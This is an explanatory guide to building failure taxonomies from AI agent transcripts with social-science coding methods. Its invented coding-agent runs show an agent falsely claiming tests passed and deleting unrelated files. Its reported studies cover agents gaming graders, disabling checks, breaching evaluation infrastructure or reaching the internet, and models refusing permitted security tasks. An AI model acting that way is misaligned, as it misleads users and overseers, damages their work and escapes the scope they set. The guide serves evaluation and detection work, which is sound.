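# Building reliable failure taxonomies from model transcripts

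## What is a failure taxonomy, and why borrow methods from social science?

A failure taxonomy is a defined set of categories for what goes wrong when an AI system is in use or under attack. Researchers build one by reading transcripts, the full records of single runs or conversations, and sorting the failures they find. Some authors call a transcript a trace, a trajectory or a log. Many of the systems are agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files or browse the web in a loop until they finish a task or hit a limit.

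Sociologists, psychologists and communication researchers have worked since at least the 1960s on how to sort large amounts of text into categories that a second reader could use. They call this qualitative coding, and several groups that study AI failures now borrow their procedures. The borrowing makes sense, but less of the method carries over than the shared vocabulary suggests.

### What a transcript contains

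Take an invented case. A company tests a coding agent on bug fixes and keeps 5,000 transcripts. In a common failure, the agent reports success without having run the tests. In a rare one, it deletes files that have nothing to do with the task. One transcript, much shortened, might look like this:

| Step | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Fix the date bug in the invoice module. Run the test suite before finishing. |
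| 2 | Model's reasoning | One function reads the month before the day. |
| 3 | Tool call | Edit `invoice/dates.py`, line 41 |
| 4 | Tool result | File saved |
| 5 | Tool call | `pytest` (the command that starts the tests) |
| 6 | Tool result | `command not found` |
| 7 | Final message | The bug is fixed and all tests pass. |
| 8 | Grade | Pass |

No test ran during this work. The fix happened to be right and later passed the company's hidden tests, so the run counts as a success.

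Real transcripts contain the same kinds of material, but far more of it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) lists model inputs, model outputs (including reasoning and tool calls), tool results, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Tool results are easy to skim past, but skipping them can mean missing important problems. The paper gives an example from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that error messages had exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which the model could have used to infer that it was being evaluated.

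How much of the record an analyst needs depends on the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, note that the execution loop alone may be enough to study an agent's capable actions, while judging whether it cheated also requires the full instructions and constraints. In the table, step 7 is false whatever the instruction was, but the analyst needs step 1 to tell whether the agent also broke a rule.

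### What a pass rate leaves out

Most agent benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, report the share of tasks passed. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) points out that a score of 75% gives no information about how the other 25% of runs fail, whether at random or systematically, recoverably or catastrophically. Kirgis and colleagues contrast two coding agents that both score zero, one because of a small syntax error and the other because it deleted an entire Git branch (a separate line of saved work).

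Passing runs hide failures as well. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes earlier work on "lucky passes", runs that succeed through brittle trial and error. The excerpt above is roughly this kind of pass. Sometimes the test itself is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues read transcripts from τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as an airline's customer service, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. When they dropped those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent would solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. A taxonomy with categories only for the agent's mistakes would have misclassified many of the runs on the flawed tasks.

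Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and that a success may not survive a small change of conditions. So how the coding agent reached its patch seems to matter even if the patch works. On the next bug, the patch may be wrong and the final message may still report that all tests pass. Some evidence suggests that checking matters in general. *Failure as a Process* summarises a study by Mehtiyev and Assunção, who compared 9,374 trajectories and found that gathering context and validating the result separated successful runs from failed ones. They also found that the familiar link between long runs and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty, so surface statistics can mislead about causes.

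### What people want a taxonomy for

The most immediate use is diagnosis, finding out where a run went wrong so that someone can fix it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) observes that a single failed step can cascade and produce visible symptoms later. Categories for diagnosis therefore have to attach to steps and separate causes from symptoms. *AgentRx* (2026) records a step number, a short description and a reason for every failure, then marks as critical the first failure from which the run could not recover. In the excerpt, the missing test command and the false final message are separate failures that need separate fixes. Installing `pytest` fixes the first, but the agent could still send a false message when another tool breaks.

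A few transcripts can be enough for diagnosis. The coding-agent taxonomy in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) came from 32 failures, and the 20 participants in its user study understood failures 2.8 times faster with explanations built on it. But 32 failures are not enough to measure how common each kind is. To estimate how often the agent deletes unrelated files, the company needs a sample that represents all 5,000 runs, a rule that gives a definite answer for each run, and a rough estimate of how often the coders get that answer wrong. It also can't take the figure from someone else's paper. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a published distribution of failures describes the tasks, systems and permissions of that study, and is not a base rate for frontier coding agents.

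Comparing models also requires giving them the same tasks and applying the same categories to each in the same way. Even then, shares can mislead because they hide the number of labels. *UniACE* (2026), an evaluation framework for agents, gives each failed run one or more labels from a list of six, then reports each label's share of all the labels that model received. A model with 5 timeouts among 10 labels therefore has the same timeout share as a model with 500 among 1,000. Since only failed runs receive labels, the comparison would also leave out the excerpt above.

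Automatic detectors are programs or language models that search new transcripts for a known failure. They need definitions explicit enough to follow without asking the author. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search the full trajectories of its cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defines as going outside the task's scope or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit.

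How accurate a detector must be depends on its use. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. The event is rare and a person can check each alarm by hand, so it matters most that the detector doesn't miss a case. If it flags 60 of the 5,000 transcripts for deleted files and only 4 of those flags are correct, someone can review them all in an afternoon or two. Tolerating as many false alarms would be a mistake for the common failure, untested success, because hundreds of them would be counted in the estimate of how often it happens.

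### Three traditions of coding

Grounded theory is the tradition that AI researchers cite most readily. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), the sociologists Glaser and Strauss complained that most writing on method dealt with testing theories, and set out to explain how to discover theories in data. Glaser's earlier article, *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965), describes the central procedure. While coding an incident, the analyst compares it with earlier incidents in the same category. In Glaser's example, nurses' remarks about dying patients, such as "He was so young", went into a category called "social loss". Comparing them showed that nurses recalculated the loss as they learned more about a patient, and that care tended to vary with it. The resulting theory consists of categories, their properties, and the relations between them. Glaser acknowledges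 that the method does not guarantee that two analysts with the same data will reach the same result.

In content analysis, by contrast, the researcher fixes the categories first, writes detailed instructions, and has independent coders apply them. The result is a measurement, such as a table of which texts contain which features, that another team should be able to reproduce. Klaus Krippendorff, its best-known methodologist, defined content analysis as a technique for "making replicable and valid inferences from texts" to the contexts of their use (2004 edition of his textbook, quoted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*).

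Thematic analysis is the loosest of the three. Braun and Clarke, in *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (2006), define it as a method, not tied to any particular theory, for identifying, analysing and reporting patterns, or themes. It yields a set of themes and an interpretation of what they mean for the research question. A theme need not be frequent. In Clarke's study of 26 talk shows about lesbian and gay parents, the six key themes each appeared in between 2 and 22 of the shows. That matters for the file deletions, which a purely numerical cut-off would drop from the taxonomy. Braun and Clarke's later overview, *Thematic Analysis* (2022), distinguishes several schools, which disagree about whether to measure agreement between coders.

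AI researchers tend to name grounded theory as their method when the result they want is closer to content analysis. Braun and Clarke noted in 2006 that much work described as grounded theory was grounded theory "lite", which uses the coding procedures without the commitment to build a theory. *AgentRx* shows how grounded theory and content analysis can be combined. Its annotators began without a list of categories, wrote memos, compared new labels with old ones and merged them into categories. They then froze the definitions and moved from discovery to measurement, applying the definitions to the remaining trajectories and recoding the earlier ones. Glaser thought that one pass of constant comparison could not do both jobs, and left testing to later, more rigorous work. *AgentRx* partly separates the two, since its annotators coded one group of trajectories entirely under the frozen definitions.

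### The vocabulary, applied to one transcript

A code is a short label that records what happens in a passage or a whole transcript. Open coding means labelling without a list fixed in advance. A reader of the excerpt might write "test command missing" at step 6 and "claims tests passed" at step 7. The reader might then stop and write a memo, as Glaser advises. A memo is a dated note of an observation, a doubt or a decision, such as "12 May. The agent tried to run the tests. Does a failed attempt count as running them? Leaning no, since no test ran."

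The next step is axial coding, which Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* as linking open codes across documents, for example by cause, condition or consequence, and grouping them into higher-level categories. Here the category might be "unverified claims of success", with a missing tool as one condition and an untested patch in the customer's software as a consequence. Axial coding is useful for a failure taxonomy because it separates the broken environment from the agent's response to it, though not all grounded theorists consider the step necessary.

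A codebook is the written list of codes that coding produces. In the structured form that Braun and Clarke describe, each code has a label, a definition, instructions for recognising it, exclusions and examples. A failure taxonomy is a codebook of failures, with the codes grouped into categories. Coding is inductive while the analyst derives codes from the transcripts, and deductive once the analyst applies a finished codebook to them.

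### Consistent and wrong

Coding is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the codes capture the failures they are meant to capture. Suppose the company's codebook has a rule to mark a transcript "success reported without running the tests" if the agent claims success and no test command appears. Two careful readers could easily apply this rule and agree on all 5,000 transcripts. Both would leave the excerpt unmarked, because `pytest` appears at step 5. Their coding would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would miss every case in which the test command failed to start.

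Dubois and colleagues ran into this problem. They suspected that models were refusing parts of a set of cybersecurity tasks, so they wrote a scanner that searched the models' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". A search like that returns the same results every time, but when they read the results by hand, they found clear refusals that contained none of the obvious keywords. The wording also varied, especially between model generations. If they had used the scanner to compare generations, part of the measured difference would have come from wording rather than from how often the models refused.

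Content analysts usually treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for validity. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that narrowing the instructions until coders can't disagree may make coding more reliable but less valid. The rule about test commands is a small example of this problem.

### Where the analogy with interviews strains

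Collections of model transcripts are far larger than the datasets social scientists usually code by hand. Braun and Clarke expect analysts to read and reread every item in their data. At ten minutes each, reading 5,000 transcripts once would take about 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work, and 5,000 is a modest collection. After four incidents in which its model Claude reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned its stored transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. People can't read that many transcripts, so choosing which ones to read and automating the coding become part of the method.

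Transcripts are also machine-generated, and their text comes from more sources than the two speakers in an interview. An agent's transcript combines text from the benchmark, the model, the tools, and the scaffold, which is the software that supplies the model with prompts and tools. Kirgis and colleagues note that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent could see. But the regular format lets a simple program extract, for example, every `command not found` message in the collection.

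Repetition is an advantage over interviews, because a model can start the same task fresh each time, while a person remembers earlier interviews. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 cybersecurity tasks 10 times each, for 400 runs. If the coding agent makes its false claim in nine runs out of ten on one task and never on another, the company learns that the failure depends on the task, which no single transcript could show. It can then install the missing test command, rerun the task and see whether the claim disappears.

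The analogy with social science is weakest here because an interviewer can ask a participant what they meant, while a researcher reading a model's transcript has only its written reasoning as the nearest substitute. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that systems that "think" in human language give overseers a chance to look for an intent to misbehave. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it isn't a reliable account of what the model is doing. Lu and colleagues found enough agents that announced a change of plan and never carried it out to make this a separate category.

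Coders in content analysis classify a text independently of what its author intended, as Baden and colleagues explain, and this practice is useful for failure taxonomies too. The code "claims that tests passed when the transcript contains no test result" follows it, and anyone can check that code against steps 5 to 7. "Lied about the tests" would require a finding about intent, and the eight rows of the excerpt are not enough to establish one.

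## Which transcripts should be read, and what is being labelled?

Suppose the company can pay people to read 200 of its 5,000 coding-agent transcripts. It should choose them differently depending on whether it wants to know how common the failures are or which failures exist.

### Sampling for counts and sampling for discovery

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection. If the agent reports success without running a test in 60 of 200 randomly sampled transcripts, the best estimate for the whole collection is 30%. But random sampling often misses rare failures. If the agent deleted unrelated files in 10 of the 5,000 runs, a random sample of 200 will miss all 10 about two-thirds of the time.

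Stratified sampling divides the collection into groups and draws at random within each group, at different rates if necessary. Suppose a short program finds that 250 of 5,000 transcripts contain a delete command. The readers take 100 of these and 100 of the other 4,750, and find three wrongful deletions in the first group and none in the second. Each transcript read in the first group stands for 2.5 transcripts, so the estimate is 7.5 deletions in 5,000 runs, or 0.15%. Dividing 3 by 200 without this weighting would give 1.5%, ten times the weighted estimate. Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of oversampling for rare but important cases, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. Stratified sampling supports both counting and discovery as long as the company records the selection rates. But the program can put transcripts in the wrong group. A search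 for delete commands, for example, could miss an agent that deletes files through a Python script.

In theoretical sampling, a method from Glaser and Strauss, the analyst chooses the next cases to fill gaps in the analysis. A reader who has seen several false claims follow a missing test command might next look for runs in which the command was missing and the agent admitted it. Comparing the two could show what separates an honest report from a false one. Theoretical sampling is probably the best way to develop categories, but it gives no usable counts, because the reader went looking for particular cases. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at places such as tasks where repeated attempts got different scores, runs that hit a limit, and successes with suspiciously few steps. They also suggest reading only the start and end of some transcripts to cover more transcripts. That would be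 risky for the company, since the failed test command and the deletion may both be in the middle.

Choosing transcripts for convenience can also bias a sample. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs are longer on average than their successful ones, and vary more in length. Readers who pick short transcripts to save time will therefore see too many successes. A sensible plan is to use theoretical sampling while the categories are still changing, then draw a fresh random or stratified sample to count how often each category occurs.

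### Ten runs of one task are not ten observations

If the 5,000 transcripts come from 500 bugs with ten attempts each, a random draw of transcripts is still fine. Picking 20 bugs and reading all ten attempts at each would be a mistake, because attempts at the same bug tend to turn out similarly.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the arithmetic. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the variance of an estimated rate is

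B/n + W/(nT)

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. The share of the total variance that lies between tasks, B/(B + W), is the intraclass correlation, or ρ. Rewriting the formula with ρ shows that the variance is 1 + (T − 1)ρ times what it would be if all *nT* runs were independent. With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so 200 transcripts from 20 bugs carry about as much information as 36 transcripts from 36 different bugs.

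On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ from 0.30 to 0.77 for whether answers were correct. Coded behaviours may cluster less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports values between 0.08 and 0.16 for three measures of agent behaviour among sessions in the same code repository. Even a ρ of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance when there are ten runs per task.

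The company should therefore read transcripts from as many different bugs as it can, and calculate its margins of error from bugs rather than from transcripts. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which has 15 tasks and five attempts per task in each condition, treats the task as the unit of analysis and resamples whole tasks. Repeated runs are still worth reading to find out whether a failure depends on the task or on luck.

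### Why successful runs belong in the sample

Reading only failed runs misses some failures, because a run can pass the hidden tests and still end with an untrue message. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check transcripts against them. In one customer-service run, the agent cancelled the right two flights and earned full marks on the benchmark, but never checked that the cancellations had gone through. The tool gave the run 85 out of 100 because of procedural violations that the benchmark score did not capture. Not all of these were serious; one was a remark that the new itinerary made more sense.

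*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) offers a stricter check. A language model flagged 32 airline runs for violations even though GPT-5 had received full marks in them, and a case-by-case analysis confirmed violations in 30, including unauthorised compensation and misstated cancellation rules. The paper's list of errors also has a code for actions that an agent claims to have taken but hasn't, which is close to the company's common failure. The flags were mostly right, but the analysis doesn't show how many violations the model missed.

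Reviewers also need successful runs for comparison. If the agent skips the tests as often in successful runs as in failed ones, skipping them does little to explain the failures.

### The study of 6,390 transcripts

One of the larger published examples is the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*. Nine models from two developers each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent has to find a secret string, the flag, by exploiting or taking apart a computer system. Many of the 6,390 transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words.

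The team began by reading a selection of failed runs from ten tasks, looking for bugs and for signs that a model could have done better with a different setup. It then used programs to measure the length of the transcripts, the types of message and the use of tools. Finally, it searched for key phrases and had GPT-4.1 check single messages for particular statements, such as a claim that the task was unsolvable. The main quality problems were these:

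| Problem | Model | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in plain words | B4 | 30% of transcripts |
| Refused in plain words | B5 | 10% of transcripts |
| Triggered a usage-policy warning | B5 | 31% of transcripts |
| Called the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do | B1, B2, B3 | 20–60% of messages, on ten unsolved tasks |
| Wrote messages without calling a tool | B1, B2, B3 | more than 25% of messages |

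The refusals affected the results most. Model B4 did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so AISI could not tell whether it could solve those tasks. From the pass rate alone, the refusals would have looked like a lack of skill.

The refusal figure is more reliable than those based on GPT-4.1's labels. It comes from a phrase search, which gives a minimum that anyone can check, whereas AISI only spot-checked the labels. AISI acknowledges that it read transcripts by hand without a fixed protocol or a sampling procedure that could put statistical bounds on how common a problem was. It read only failed runs this way, so the manual reading could not reveal flaws in successful ones.

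### What receives the code

Model B4 also shows how much the unit of coding matters. It refused in a little over 200 transcripts, each roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of its messages in them were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent these messages through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. If refusals were counted by message instead of by transcript, B4's would far outnumber every other failure in the study.

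A coder can label a single message, a step (a tool call with its result), an episode (a run of steps with one purpose, such as one bug fix) or the whole transcript. Here is another invented transcript from the coding agent, with codes attached to messages and steps:

| Step | Content | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction: fix the tax and discount bugs, and run the tests after each fix | |
| 2 | Edits `tax.py` | |
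| 3 | Runs `pytest`; result: `command not found` | Test command missing |
| 4 | "Tax bug fixed, tests pass." | False claim about tests |
| 5 | Edits `discount.py` | |
| 6 | Runs `pytest`; result: `command not found` | Test command missing |
| 7 | "Discount bug fixed, tests pass." | False claim about tests |
| 8 | Deletes the folder `archive/2023` | Deletes unrelated files |
| 9 | "Both bugs fixed. All tests pass." | False claim about tests |

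The same transcript gives different counts under different rules:

| Rule | Test command missing | False claim | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code every message and step | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Code the whole transcript, all codes that apply | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code only the agent's first error | – | 1 | 0 |

Deletion makes up a quarter of the agent's failures under the first rule, half under the second and none under the third. No rule is wrong in itself, but a figure like "25% of failures were deletions" is meaningless without the unit. Prevalence, the share of transcripts in which a failure occurs, needs a yes or no for each transcript. It is safest to code each occurrence and record its step number, because three false claims can later be reduced to one "yes" but can't be recovered from it.

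A drawback of fine units is that many failures cannot be seen in a single message. A coder can tell that "All tests pass" at step 9 is false only by reading steps 3 and 6. AISI found that its scanner was more reliable on single messages than on whole transcripts. Scanning single messages suits refusals, but it could not catch this false claim. The coder should label the message but be allowed to read everything before it.

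Some failures span several transcripts. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes a user who asks for file-encryption code in one conversation and a ransom page in another. Each request can look harmless alone, so the unit being labelled has to be a set of transcripts.

Researchers disagree about whether to label the first error or every error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) has people verify where the first mistake occurred in each long run. *EgoUseBench* (2026) uses a narrower rule, labelling the earliest error that contributes to the failure and remains uncorrected. If the invented run failed because a hidden test needed the archived files, the label under that rule would go to the deletion at step 8 rather than the false claim at step 4. *AgentRx* similarly marks the first error from which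 a run could not recover. *ProbeAgent* (2026) records each error in a failed run separately.

Coding one error per run suits repair, because later errors are often consequences of earlier ones. It is a poor way to count harmful actions, because a trivial slip can be coded while a deletion in the same run is left out. Coding every error can count the same mistake several times. Sharma and colleagues warn that one invented tool argument can break the rule on arguments, disrupt the plan and spoil the final result, producing three violations. They also found that overlapping rules can penalise a single action twice. A codebook that allows several codes therefore needs a rule for when two codes describe the same event.

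### Faults of the test and failures of the model

In the transcript above, the missing `pytest` is the company's fault and the false claims are the agent's. Dubois and colleagues advise looking at environment problems first, because they can distort any measurement of the model.

Such problems are common even in carefully built tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 command-line tasks, even though people and language models had reviewed the tasks before release. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the grading didn't match the instructions. For example, one grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions never mentioned. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since release. In 29%, the environment was at fault, for example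 because it had too little memory. Some tasks had more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

After the repairs, agents' scores changed by up to 12 percentage points, though the ranking of the 19 agents stayed almost the same. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. A taxonomy built on the old transcripts would have attributed many of those rejections to weaknesses in the model.

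Timeouts are harder to assign. They ended more than half of the failed runs on the repaired benchmark, but the share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the scaffold. For GPT-5.4, a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds mostly closed when Buchanan and colleagues extended the time limits. Whether a timeout counts as the agent's failure depends on whether the company wants to measure speed. Timeouts should probably have their own code, with the time limit noted beside it.

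An agent can still misbehave when the test is broken, so the fault and the agent's response need separate codes. Stein and colleagues found an agent on BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, that lacked a software package it needed and built a fake demonstration that the grader accepted. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. If a codebook forces a choice between "environment" and "model", the label for each of these transcripts will omit either the fault or the response.

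The scaffold can also be at fault. Stein and colleagues examined the top entry on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and found that its developers had given the agent correct answers in an instruction file. When they replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place.

### How often agents cheat on benchmarks

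The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched its old evaluation transcripts for unintended shortcuts, which involve both a gap in the test and an action by the agent. Hamin and Edelman, who describe the review, count a run as cheating if the model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, and so undermines the measurement. They distinguish two kinds of cheating, finding the solution somewhere it should not have been available and gaming the automatic grader.

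CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had several language models score each one against a list of known tricks, with examples of what to include and exclude, plus an "other" category for new tricks (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). Each model gave a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5. The models also saw the intended solution, which NIST reports made them more reliable at spotting shortcuts. People then checked every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

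| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of transcripts (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture-the-flag tasks) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a newer, already corrected version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real fix, for example by disabling a check | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security holes) | Crashed the server without using the intended hole | 4.8% |

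The percentages are lower bounds because the human check removed false alarms but could not restore cases that the screening models had missed. They also combine results from very different models. The 0.2% on SWE-bench Verified is five runs out of about 2,500, and CAISI attributes all five to o4-mini, for which they make up 1% of runs. The mix of models and the number of attempts varied between benchmarks, so the table can't show which benchmark is most prone to cheating.

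Failed attempts were much more common. On Cybench, every model tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess ever worked. Much of the apparent conflict between published rates comes from whether a study counts attempts or successes. AISI's later study of its own cybersecurity tests counted attempts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Stein and colleagues searched Cybench transcripts with a different method and found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. They put this at about four times earlier estimates, but 3.4% is a share of successful runs and CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, so the two are not directly comparable. For the company, an attempted deletion that a permission error blocked should have its own code, because it caused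 no damage but shows what the agent might do with wider permissions.

### Removing personal data

The company has to deal with personal data in the sample before anyone reads it. A coding agent's transcripts can contain developers' names, email addresses, passwords and customer records from test files. Dubois and colleagues include filtering out such data in transcript preparation, before exploration begins.

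Crudely deleting personal details can destroy evidence. If a filter blanks out the whole path `/home/maria/archive`, a coder can no longer tell whether the agent deleted files outside its task. Replacing "maria" with "user_1" keeps the path's structure. Using the same replacement throughout also lets a coder see that two transcripts involve the same person, which matters for failures that only show up across several conversations. But Stein and colleagues point out that someone could identify a user by piecing together their requests. They assume strict access controls as well as anonymised logs. The company might keep the links between transcripts in a separate file, open only to the coders who need them.

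## How do notes on single transcripts become a codebook?

The company has chosen its 200 transcripts and replaced the personal details in them. Now someone has to turn them into a list of failures that a colleague could apply without asking what each entry means. Coders read the transcripts, label the failures, group the labels into categories and write definitions. They keep returning to earlier steps, and they spend much of their time fixing definitions that seemed fine until they read the next transcript.

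### First reading and open codes

Reading the first ten or so transcripts from start to finish, without labelling anything, helps a coder learn what an ordinary run looks like. A coder who has never seen the agent clean up after itself may mistake a harmless deletion for a failure.

The next step is open coding, in which the coder writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of their courses for engineers, Husain and Shankar (2025) compare this to keeping a journal and advise beginners to focus on the first failure in each transcript, since it may cause the later ones. *How to do a grounded theory study*, which works through a study of dental practices, cites the sociologist Kathy Charmaz's advice to code quickly, stay close to the data and use verbs ending in "-ing". For example, "claiming tests passed"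 records what the agent did, whereas "dishonesty" judges it and "testing" only names a topic.

Here are five invented runs with their first open codes. In each one, the model was told to fix a single bug and run the full test suite before finishing.

| Run | What the agent did | Final message | Open codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Edits `tax.py`; runs no tests | "Tax fixed. All tests pass." | Skipping tests; claiming tests passed |
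| Login | Edits `login.py`; runs `pytest`; result: `command not found` | "Login fixed. All tests pass." | Finding test command missing; claiming tests passed |
| Dates | Edits `dates.py`; runs one of 14 test files; result: `6 passed` | "Dates fixed. All tests pass." | Running one test file; claiming all tests passed |
| Export | Finds the disk full; deletes the folder `backups/`; edits `export.py`; runs all tests; result: `212 passed` | "Export fixed. All tests pass." | Deleting backups to free space |
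| Search | Writes `scratch.py` to try out a fix, then deletes it; edits `search.py`; runs `pytest`; result: `command not found` | "Search fixed. I could not run the tests because pytest is missing." | Deleting own scratch file; finding test command missing; admitting tests did not run |

The coder should record what a tool returned separately from how the model interpreted it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also recommends preserving this distinction in transcripts. In the dates run, the tool returned `6 passed`, which the model interpreted as "All tests pass". If the coder writes down only "tests pass", a reader can't tell whether the note records the tool's output or the model's interpretation.

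Annotating transcripts is slow. The annotators in *AgentRx* needed 20 to 24 minutes per transcript on average, depending on the kind of task. At that pace, one person would need nearly two weeks of full-time work to annotate 200 transcripts.

### Comparing runs and grouping the codes

The coder compares each new transcript with the earlier ones. *Sport Administrators' Perspectives on Advancing Safe Sport* quotes Charmaz's definition of this method, constant comparison, which starts by comparing data with data, then data with category and category with category.

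In both the login and search runs, the agent couldn't run the tests because a command was missing. It claimed in the login run that the tests had passed, but admitted in the search run that it couldn't run them. So the missing command can't fully explain the claim. The dates run is harder to classify because the agent did run some tests, but claimed much more in its final message than those tests showed. It might belong with the tax and login runs, or it might need its own code.

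In axial coding, the coder might then group these codes into three categories: environment faults (a missing test command, a full disk), unsupported reports, and actions outside the task. In both the login run and the export run, the agent first hit an environment fault, then worked around it in a way the user would not have wanted and didn't mention it. Two runs are only enough for a hunch, but the coder can follow it up by reading, for example, runs in which the agent met a locked file or lacked a password.

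Comparing the categories with each other reveals overlaps that the definitions have to allow for. For example, a transcript in which an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass would belong to both "unsupported reports" and "actions outside the task".

### Writing a definition and trying it out

*Codebook Development for Team-Based Qualitative Analysis* (MacQueen et al., 1998) gives each code six parts: a name, a short definition, a full definition, a rule for when to use it, a rule for when not to use it, and examples. The short definition is a reminder for someone who already knows the code. Coders usually work out the rule for when not to use a code last, because they first have to find cases that almost fit.

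Suppose the first draft for the company's common failure is the single line "The agent reports success without running the tests." The tax run fits, and so does the login run if a command that never started doesn't count as running the tests. The draft wrongly includes the search run, in which the agent wrote "Search fixed" and no test ran. That run is a near-miss, a case that resembles the failure without being one, because the agent told the user exactly what it had not done. The draft also misses the dates run because six tests ran, even though the agent gave that user the same unfounded assurance as in the tax run.

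The coder, whose initials are R.K., writes a memo:

> 14 May, R.K. Code: success without tests, version 1. The search run fits our definition, but the agent said openly that it couldn't run the tests. The dates run doesn't fit, but its message would mislead the customer. I think I had been treating the skipped tests as the failure, but what bothers me in these runs is that the agent reports a result it doesn't have. I considered a separate code for partial test runs but won't add one yet, because we have only one case and the repair would probably be the same. I also don't want "false" in the name, because "all tests pass" can be true by luck. I'll define the code by what the agent claims and whether it has a result to support the claim, then recode everything read so far.

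The memo led to version 2 of the entry, which stands here beside the entry for the rare failure:

| Part | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Unsupported test claim | Deletion outside the task |
| Short definition | The agent reports a test result that it does not have. | The agent deletes existing files without needing to for the task. |
| Full definition | In a message to the user, the agent states or implies that tests passed, and no earlier tool result in the transcript supports the whole claim. It makes no difference whether the code later proves correct. | The agent removes or empties a file or folder that existed before the run, and neither the instruction nor the fix required it. It makes no difference why the agent did so. |
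| When to use | No test ran; the test command failed to start; the tests covered less than the agent claims; the tests ran before the last edit to the code; the result shows failed tests. | The agent used a delete command, a script or another tool; the agent restored the file later. |
| When not to use | The agent says that it did not run the tests, or makes no claim about them. | The agent created the file during the same run; a permission error blocked the deletion (use "Attempted deletion"). |
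| Examples | Yes: the login run, "All tests pass" after `command not found`. No: the search run, "I could not run the tests". | Yes: the export run, where the agent deleted `backups/` to free disk space. No: the search run, where it deleted its own `scratch.py`. |

The search run appears in both entries as an example of what to leave out. Near-misses tend to make better examples than clear cases like the tax run, which few people need help labeling. The rule about tests that ran before the last edit comes from outside the five runs. R.K. might add it after reading a transcript in which an agent tested its work, changed one more line and reported the old result.

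### What memos are for

The memo, unlike the finished entry, shows why R.K. kept partial test runs under the same code. It also shows that the grounds were weak, since there was only one such case. If ten more turn up, a colleague can reopen the decision knowing the reasons for it. Without the memo, the colleague would either treat the matter as settled or argue it again from scratch.

The memo also shows that R.K. had assumed the skipped tests were the failure, probably because the company first described its problem that way. Another coder could reasonably argue that the search run is still a failure of some kind, because the user asked for tests and got none. That view could justify a separate code for unfinished instructions, but it would be much harder to discuss if R.K. had changed the wording without writing the memo.

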